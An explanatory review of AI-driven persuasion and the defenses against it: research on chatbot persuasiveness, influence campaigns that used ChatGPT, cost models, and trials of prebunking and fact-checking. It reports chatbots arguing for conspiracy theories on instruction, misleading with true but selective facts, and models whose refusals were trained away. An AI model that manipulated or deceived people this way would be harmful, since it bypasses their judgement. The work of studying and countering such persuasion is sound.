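# Societal defenses against automated persuasion: prebunking, media literacy, provenance and fact-checking

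## What is automated persuasion, and where can society step in?

Automated persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to write messages or hold conversations meant to change what people believe or do. The messages can be social media posts, articles, emails or comic strips. The conversations take place with chatbots, which reply in ordinary language and can adapt each reply to the person typing. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, describe the technology as dual-use, because the systems that can fill a political debate with misleading posts can also talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

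To limit harmful uses, AI companies build restrictions (model-level safeguards) into their models and services, such as a refusal to write propaganda. Other defenses work on people, media and institutions. Schools teach pupils to judge sources (media literacy), platforms attach notes to misleading posts, and publishers sign image files so that readers can trace where they came from. Psychologists have developed prebunking, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulation and explains it before they encounter the real thing.

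### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Persuasion, broadly, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately gets around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a type of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion, which works by force, and nudging, which changes how options appear to the person choosing.

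On this account, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, because it bypasses the target's judgment. It also harms the target if it changes what they do in a way that goes against their interests. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

In practice, reasoning and manipulation are hard to separate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives another hard case, a persuader who picks only the facts that support one side.

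Misinformation is a narrower idea. According to *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, researchers typically use the term for claims that lack any evidence or are verifiably false. A message can mislead without making any such claims. Suppose a chatbot has instructions to turn a parent against a vaccine without saying anything false. It can accurately report that more vaccinated people died this year than last year, but leave out that ten times as many people had the vaccine this year and that they died at a lower rate than the unvaccinated. The parent would come away with a false belief even though every sentence would pass a fact-check.

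Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, is much older than chatbots. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, builds on decades of work showing that emphasis, the order of arguments and even the precision of a number can shift people's judgment. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. This made it much less persuasive, but it still had some effect. It stressed suggestive facts, dropped context, and placed true claims together to imply something false. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and note that fact-checkers cannot flag an accurate claim.

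Persuaders still use false statements more often than misleading but true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people toward particular answers. They used misleading but true statements without any false ones in fewer than one conversation in fifty. The count is rough, since judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. These persuaders were also free to lie. Persuaders who expect a fact-check have more reason to mislead with true statements, so a defense that looks only for false claims would probably lead some of them to do so.

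### Why safeguards inside the models leave a gap

To guard against automated persuasion, developers train a model to decline certain requests or give it standing instructions to use only accurate claims. The company running the service can also look for abuse and close accounts. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described action against two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind sham journalists and a think tank.

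Some of these safeguards work well, but protection depends on which company's model a propagandist uses. When Costello and colleagues instructed four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories or declined, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed.

The larger problem is that a propagandist need not deal with a company at all, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) lets other organisations host and modify it themselves, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. No provider can then close the user's account, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Costello and colleagues showed how thoroughly such training works by using a version of GPT-4o with virtually all its safeguards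 removed.

Open-weight models are also only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

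Both indexes measure general ability, and neither tests persuasion directly. Still, an ability that a company restricts in its newest public model will probably be available without restrictions a few months later, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. Stricter rules at the leading companies are useful because they delay the spread of such abilities, but they cannot prevent it.

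Another gap would remain even if every model were closed, because many of the requests behind a deceptive campaign are harmless on their own and the deception happens after the model has produced its output.

### One message, six steps

In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a campaign whose operators, according to its report *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Among other things, they wanted comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which the operator pays for electricity supply to be available in the future.

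The first step is writing. The operators gave ChatGPT reporting from a legitimate regional newspaper and asked for material that blamed data centers for rising household costs. ChatGPT refused to produce inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it produced the material on electricity, which any local campaigner might have requested. The second step is publication. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the images and comments beside links to real news stories. The third step is distribution, for which they added hashtags. The operators also had ChatGPT edit a work report about Facebook, which described a fuller plan that combined groups, pages, paid advertising and accounts that boosted one another.

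Many campaigns seem to fail at the next step, getting people to see the message. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the effort did not appear to have been effective. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), typical social media posts from a Russian campaign that built a sham research institute drew few views. Its channels on the messaging service Telegram did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. In 2024, Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that AI adds volume and improves translation but does not solve distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

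In the last two steps, someone who sees the comic may come to believe that data centers are raising their bill, and may then act on that belief by sharing the strip, complaining to a local official or voting differently. The belief might even be correct, but the operators hid who was speaking and why.

Each defense acts at one or more of these steps:

| Step | What happens | Defenses that act here |
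|---|---|---|
| Written | A model produces the text, image or reply | Model-level safeguards; account bans by AI companies |
| Published | An account posts the message, or a site puts a chatbot online | Platforms' removal of fake accounts |
| Distributed | Followers, advertising and ranking systems carry it | Platforms' limits on the reach of misleading posts |
| Seen | A person reads the post or enters the chat | AI labels; AI warnings; provenance records; crowd-written notes |
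| Believed | The person accepts the claim | Prebunking; media literacy; fact-checks by professionals, volunteers or AI |
| Acted on | The person shares, buys, votes or refuses a vaccine | Lessons in checking before sharing; corrections that arrive before the decision |

An AI label is a visible mark saying that a post, image or text was made with AI, while an AI warning tells people before or during a conversation that the chatbot may be trying to persuade them. A provenance record is a checkable history of where a file came from and how it changed. It has to be added to the file at the start and survive publication and distribution, or the reader has nothing to inspect. A watermark, a signal hidden in the content that software can detect, has to do much the same. Prebunking and media literacy lessons come before the message and, if they work, help people judge it when they see it. Rice,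 in *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media*, calls prebunking preventative and fact-checking corrective for this reason. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) also sorts defenses by stage, drawing on interviews and a survey of misinformation experts.

In a private conversation with a chatbot, writing, publishing and seeing a message all happen within seconds. The text may never appear anywhere else, so volunteers have no post to correct and platforms have none to demote. The remaining defenses are the safeguards in the model, a warning in the chat window, and whatever the person learned beforehand.

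The effects of the steps also multiply. If a million people see a message, 2% believe it and 5% of those act, then 1,000 people act. A defense that cuts belief by a tenth lowers this to 900, but the campaign can return to 1,000 by reaching about 111,000 more people. A defense at the later steps can therefore work and still be offset if the persuader can buy exposure cheaply enough.

### How trials measure success

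Trials of these defenses mostly look at the fifth step. Researchers show people a mix of true and false claims and ask how accurate each one seems. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that the main outcome should be discernment, the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones. A lesson's effect is then the gap among people who took it minus the gap among people who did not. Suppose that without any lesson people believe 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones:

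| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Gap | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 70% | 40% | 30 points | |
| Lesson that only raises scepticism | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0 |
| Lesson that raises discernment | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 10 points |

Both lessons cut belief in false claims by ten points, so a trial that tested only false claims would rate them equally successful. But the sceptical lesson also cut belief in true claims by ten points. Before it, people judged 70% of true claims and 60% of false ones correctly; afterwards, they judged 60% of true claims and 70% of false ones correctly. This is general scepticism, which means lower belief in all claims with no gain in discernment. Some researchers call it cynicism.

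The sceptical lesson does more harm than the table suggests, because true news is far more common than false news. If a reader sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones, the lesson leads them to reject, on average, 9.5 more true claims and 0.5 more false ones.

Discernment can also hide a loss of belief in true claims. A lesson that left belief at 60% for true claims and 20% for false ones would show the same 40-point gap, with belief in true claims ten points lower. Guay and colleagues therefore want researchers to report results for true and false claims separately as well. They also point out that subtraction gives equal weight to accepting a true claim and rejecting a false one, and that anyone who disagrees with this should choose other weights and say so beforehand. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*,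 used ratings of false claims to measure misperceptions and ratings of true claims to measure scepticism. Some of the scepticism found in trials may come from their design, according to the consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

Action is harder to measure than belief. Some trials ask people what they would share and compute the same gap for their answers. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit money after talking to the chatbot. For prebunking, the consensus statement found few field studies and none that measured whether people went on to share misinformation.

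Three terms recur in reports of these trials. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so later differences between the groups that are larger than chance would produce come from the treatment. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial.

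Hoes and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of six treatments or a control group, and listed two departures from their preregistered plan, which readers can check. The interval around an estimate matters as much as the estimate itself. A gain of 10 points with an interval from 6 to 14 is good evidence that a lesson helps, but if the interval runs from −3 to 23, the lesson may have had no effect.

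## What does persuasion cost once the writing is free?

A campaign pays to produce a message and to get people to see it, and only some of those people change their minds. Its cost for each mind changed is:

**cost per persuaded person = (writing cost + exposure cost) / chance of persuasion**

The cost per persuaded person is the cost of writing and exposure per person reached, divided by the chance of persuasion. That chance is the share of people on the campaign's side after the message, minus the share who would have been on its side without it. Suppose writing costs $0.10 a person, exposure costs $1, and the message persuades one person in a hundred. Each persuaded person then costs $1.10 / 0.01 = $110. If AI makes the writing free, the cost falls to $1 / 0.01 = $100, a saving of 9%.

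Even free writing cannot bring the price of persuading one person below $100. A more persuasive message could, since raising the chance of persuasion from 1% to 2% would halve the price to $50. Cheaper exposure could also lower it.

### How strongly AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

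Points on this scale cannot go directly into the formula, because a nine-point shift could mean that many people moved slightly or that a few changed sides.

Model size mattered less than later training. Ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would shift opinion most, and sent the draft it ranked highest. This raised the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A persuader shut out by the leading companies could use the same method. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

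Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o argued this way, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings was estimated to shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all setups.

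The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models seem to use weaker material when they have to produce many claims quickly. Costello and colleagues, however, found that a chatbot limited to accurate claims was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The topic probably explains the difference, since either side of a dispute over housing policy can find plenty of true facts, while a conspiracy theory has few. If so, requiring chatbots to tell the truth gives the least protection in ordinary politics.

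Opinions about candidates are harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and opponents moved more than existing supporters (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. In all three countries, the chatbots changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

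The models had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate, but in every country, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

Newer models persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After coaching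 from the AI that had beaten them, they scored 9.7, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Speed explains most of the gap. The AI answered at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People were bad at noticing when the AI's claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to how much they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

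### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Because these figures are shares of people, they can be used directly in the formula.

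The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for shifting attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Most of the extra signing came from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not. A campaign that only needs its sympathisers to act may therefore have little use for false claims, leaving fact-checkers little to correct.

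AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In the 2026 contest, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. Signing a petition takes little effort and the donations were at most £1, so the results may not carry over to votes or vaccinations.

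### How quickly the effect fades

A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 contest, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone within about four and a half months.

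If only about a seventh of a message's effect survives, each point of lasting opinion change costs a campaign about seven times as much as a point measured on the day people see the message. A campaign can ignore this decay in the final week before a vote, so late messages are better value.

### What it costs to reach people

All of these experiments paid people to take part. To work out what a campaign would pay, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates the two steps in political scientist John Zaller's 1992 account, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it.

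Two survey experiments with 10,417 people compared how much chatbots and human-made messages changed people's views. In one, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and a teacher made the same case in a three-minute video. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The other experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

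The researchers measured the cost of getting people to receive the message by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. A second round offered $1 for taking part. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. To represent ordinary campaigning, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

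| Way of reaching a voter | Cost per person | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Unpaid chat, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Paid chat, through Meta advertisements | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper in this comparison, but the result depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The calculation uses the most pessimistic answer, 1%, for videos but assumes that chatbots keep 100% of their effect. At the median estimate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot kept only half its effect, it would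 cost roughly twice as much, between $96 and $147. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot, and they conclude that it posed no substantially greater threat than existing methods.

A more reliable finding is that little of the money went to the AI. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, so almost 99% of the $3.68 in the unpaid Meta campaign went to getting someone to talk.

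Scaling up was also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing it to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win 5,500 votes.

Models have become more persuasive since then, which lowers the price if the rest of the formula stays the same. But a better argument can't persuade the 99% of people who scroll past the invitation.

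### When the formula gives a different answer

Automation lowers the cost of conversations far more than the cost of posts. In the opening example, writing was a small part of the cost because one text can serve thousands of readers, but a conversation needs new replies for each person. At £12 an hour, the rate for ordinary online workers in the 2026 contest, a 14-minute chat costs £2.80 in wages. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for the same chat. An AI that does the job for a few cents removes a cost that used to keep long persuasive conversations rare.

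The formula also changes when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. The company that runs the chatbot, or anyone who can alter its instructions, pays nothing extra for exposure. With a running cost of $0.05 and a 1% chance of persuasion, each persuaded person would cost $5, or $1 at the five-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give influence to the companies that supply persuasive AI, which can decide what positions their models argue for. An outside propagandist would still have to pay for exposure to attract users to its own chatbot.

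Exposure also costs almost nothing when readers pass a message on. Some people are easier to persuade than others, so a campaign that starts with the easiest will pay more for each person it persuades after them.

The formula leaves out how people react to being contacted. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study in which people in the United States and Britain imagined that a campaign had contacted them through either a person or a chatbot. It found one penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI. A political party has to worry about such reactions, while a covert operation using a false name can largely ignore them.

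### What people meet outside the laboratory

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, worked with the University of Westminster on *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. They studied 112 pieces of false content that AI had made or altered, including videos, faked audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain had seen this content tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of the 112 pieces false or misleading in substance and the other 18 wrong only on narrow points.

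Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) found that 46 of the AI-generated fakes it examined had a substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, fraud or damage to health, and that 66 had little or none. These are judgments about what the content could do, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The sample is also not representative, so the proportions may not hold for AI fakes in general. AI-generated fakes now make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks.

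Such counts largely miss private chats, which matters if the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, is right about where the danger lies. Its 2026 review combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*. More recent studies found that people rated AI-written text as more accurate and credible but had grown more sceptical of images and video.

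Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), writing on behalf of the panel in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, conclude that text is the greater risk. They add that the review probably understates this risk, because most of its studies tested fixed passages and chatbots are more persuasive. The review found that explanations given in advance lowered the credibility of false content by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary), a small to moderate effect. The effects of labels varied widely.

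The ranking of text above images is less secure than the headline suggests. Finding a passage credible is only one step towards changing an opinion, most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and image generators improve faster than researchers can publish. Valenzuela and Herasimenka themselves describe a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that a former French ambassador to Israel shared in March 2026.

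### Is the limit supply or attention?

Sceptics doubt that cheap AI content will change much, because they think misinformation was never scarce. They argue that the people who read most of it seek it out because it fits what they already believe, and that everyone else mostly ignores it. More articles would then compete for the same limited attention, and better writing would add little because crude fakes already satisfy the people who want them.

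Much of the evidence above supports them. Tailored arguments barely outperformed general ones, and almost nobody who saw the Meta advertisement stayed to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that online content varies far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. Elections seem to fit the pattern too. The IPIE (2025) found that campaigns around the world widely adopted generative AI in 2024. Yet Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI content had changed the result of any major election that year.

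The election evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody can reliably detect a half-point shift in a national vote, and a shift that small can decide a close race. It also comes from a year when most AI campaign material was posts, images and audio, so we can learn little from it about conversations with the models of 2026.

The argument from demand also depends on people choosing what they read because it suits them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form may go on to ask about the tax policy behind it. That person wasn't looking for propaganda and has no particular reason to be on guard. Cheap content can also attract some attention, since a propagandist can use fake accounts to make a post look popular.

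The sceptics have the stronger argument about posts and articles because, as the formula shows, free writing saves little when exposure is the main expense. Their case is much weaker for conversations that people start themselves. How much weaker depends on how often people will talk at length, without being paid, about a contested subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Researchers have yet to measure this well.

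## Does training people in advance (prebunking) help them spot manipulation?

Prebunking grew out of inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire worked with cultural truisms, beliefs so common that people have never had to defend them, such as the belief that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. Someone who has never heard an argument against such a belief has no reply ready. McGuire proposed presenting a weak attack first, much as a vaccine presents the body with a weakened virus. *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) traces the theory to the idea of a "vaccine for brainwash".

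A modern prebunk first warns viewers that somebody may soon try to mislead them. It then shows a weakened example of the manipulation, often a joke or an invented headline, and refutes it by explaining the trick. According to *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, the warning gives people a motive to resist, and the example exposes them to the tactic before they face a real attempt. The warning is about manipulation in general, unlike an AI warning, which is about who is speaking.

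A prebunk can target a single claim or a whole technique. Before a vote, an election office might warn people that a rumour about hacked voting machines is likely to circulate and explain how officials check the machines. This gives voters facts, but someone has to predict the rumour. Training on a technique, such as scapegoating, can help with claims nobody has predicted. Its weakness is that people can't always tell from a claim's style whether it is true, since an accurate report of an epidemic can frighten people and a made-up statistic can appear in calm prose.

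Some prebunks ask people only to watch or read, while others make them practise. In the online game *Bad News*, players play a creator of misinformation and learn six common strategies by using them. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that such games work better with exercises that tell players whether they answered correctly. Videos take less effort and can run as advertisements, so the largest trials have used them.

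### One short video, from warning to quiz

In February 2025, Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34 began to see a 19-second advertisement in their story feeds. It warned them about emotional manipulation on social media and gave an invented example, the headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, some of those who had watched it saw a poll in the same feed. The poll showed an invented news headline and asked which technique the headline used. The two possible answers were fearmongering, which was correct, and false dilemma, which means pretending that only two options exist.

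*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advertisement reached 375,597 people. Among the people it reached, the researchers polled only the 45,285 (about 12%) who watched at least half of it. Of the 403 answers from these viewers, 59.6% were correct, compared with 38.2% of the 403 answers from people who had not seen the video. The difference is 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 28).

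This result is weaker than it looks. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers reserved people born in April, July and October for the control group. That is a sensible substitute, but the treated group then excluded everyone who had scrolled past the video, while the control group had no similar exclusion. People who will watch a video about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. The control group also scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many people probably found the wrong label more attractive, and the video may have partly taught viewers which label to pick.

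The earlier YouTube trial collected far more answers but found a much smaller gain. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran two 90-second videos as advertisements, one on emotional language and one on false dilemmas, and about 967,000 people watched one of the two. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one test question with four possible answers. One question used a headline claiming that the country must choose between better schools and dealing with street crime.

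The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video. Viewers recognised the technique more often, with an effect size of 0.09. If about half of the control group answered correctly, this would be a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. The result fell just short of 0.10, which the researchers had set before the trial as the smallest effect worth caring about. The effect was 0.13 for the video on false dilemmas and 0.05 for the one on emotional language.

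### What a correct answer leaves out

Naming a manipulation technique is a narrow skill. In six laboratory studies with 6,464 Americans, Roozenbeek and colleagues also asked participants how trustworthy each post was and whether they would share it. The closer a question was to behaviour, the smaller the effect.

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, found the same pattern in a larger trial. Before the June 2024 European elections, Google and its partners ran videos about scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents with personal attacks. The campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. About three months after the vote, 19,735 people aged 45 or over watched one of these videos or a film of Lionel Messi's football highlights. They then judged a mix of manipulative and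 neutral posts on the same subjects. For example, one manipulative post blamed teenagers' online shopping for the failure of local businesses, while the neutral version gave a figure for shopping addiction.

The table gives effects in standard deviations. The European figures are for the 50-second versions of the videos.

| Question | Roozenbeek and colleagues, first five laboratory studies | Biddlestone and colleagues | What it leaves out |
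|---|---|---|---|
| Which technique, if any, does this post use? | 0.28 to 0.68 | 0.21 to 0.36 more correct answers on manipulative posts; 0.13 to 0.20 fewer on neutral posts | Whether the person would have believed the post |
| How trustworthy or manipulative is it? | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.12 | Whether the claim is true |
| Would you share it? | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.07 for the scapegoating video | What the person really shares |

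After watching a video, people more often mistook neutral posts for manipulative ones. Biddlestone and colleagues report a combined score that hides this, because they subtract the share of correct answers on neutral posts from the share on manipulative ones. Wrongly accusing a neutral post therefore raises a person's score. The trial's largest effect, 0.38, is on this measure. Counting these errors against the videos instead would cancel more than half of the gain for the 50-second versions and nearly all of it for the 20-second ones.

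The ratings are better evidence than the multiple-choice answers, because a list of techniques may push people to pick one. When people rated how manipulative each post was from 1 to 7, the 50-second videos widened the gap between manipulative and neutral posts by about 0.2 points and left ratings of neutral posts unchanged. Willingness to share improved slightly, mainly because people became more willing to share neutral posts, but the scapegoating video also made them a little more willing to share posts that used scapegoating. During the election campaign, Google's surveys on YouTube found an average improvement of only 1.53%.

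Google's Jigsaw unit, which develops prebunking videos, paid for the Instagram study, and its staff were among the researchers in the YouTube and European trials. None of the three trials tracked what people posted afterward.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a prebunking video about emotional language on Twitter, now X. They targeted 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation with ads showing either that video or a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or reposted. In the first of their two studies, links to unreliable sites made up about 0.47% of the links in both groups. However, the platform showed ads to only about 7.5% of the targeted users, so a modest effect would have been too small to detect. The researchers could also produce significant effects in opposite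 directions by changing how many hours around the campaign they compared, so an impressive result from a single time window is weak evidence.

Simulated feeds give researchers more control. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 3,832 people. The researchers interrupted the feed with the emotional-language video and recorded how long people lingered on posts and what they liked and shared. With real tweets, the video changed almost nothing. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed mixed invented posts that used several techniques. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when every post in the feed came from the set written to test emotional language.

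McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result than Wang and colleagues. In their study of 2,430 people in Britain, inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts on a simulated platform more than tags marking posts as false did. The choice of posts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues measured engagement with emotional tweets, many of which could have been honest, so engaging with them was not always a mistake, whereas people had good reason to avoid the posts that McPhedran and colleagues used.

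### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A lesson that makes people catch more false headlines may have made them better at telling true headlines from false ones, or only more sceptical in general. Researchers in this dispute separate the two effects with signal detection theory, where the first is called a change in discrimination and the second a change in response bias.

In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players just answered "false" more often. Four teams that repeated an early *Bad News* study found that the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* cites Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and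 also found that people became more sceptical in general without getting better at distinguishing true from false.

The dispute extends to prebunking videos. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five experiments on prebunking against emotional language. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the lesson helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true content from false only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether content is true. The researchers suggest that people on social media tend to overlook accuracy, so they don't use what they learned about emotional wording to judge whether content is true.

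Results also vary from one video to the next. *Tune in to the prebunking network* describes a trial of three videos about fallacies with 1,603 participants. Each video made people better at detecting the fallacy it covered, but the paper reports better discernment only for the one on the strawman, which means attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument. The video on moving the goalposts appeared to make people distrust all the relevant posts, whether or not they contained the fallacy.

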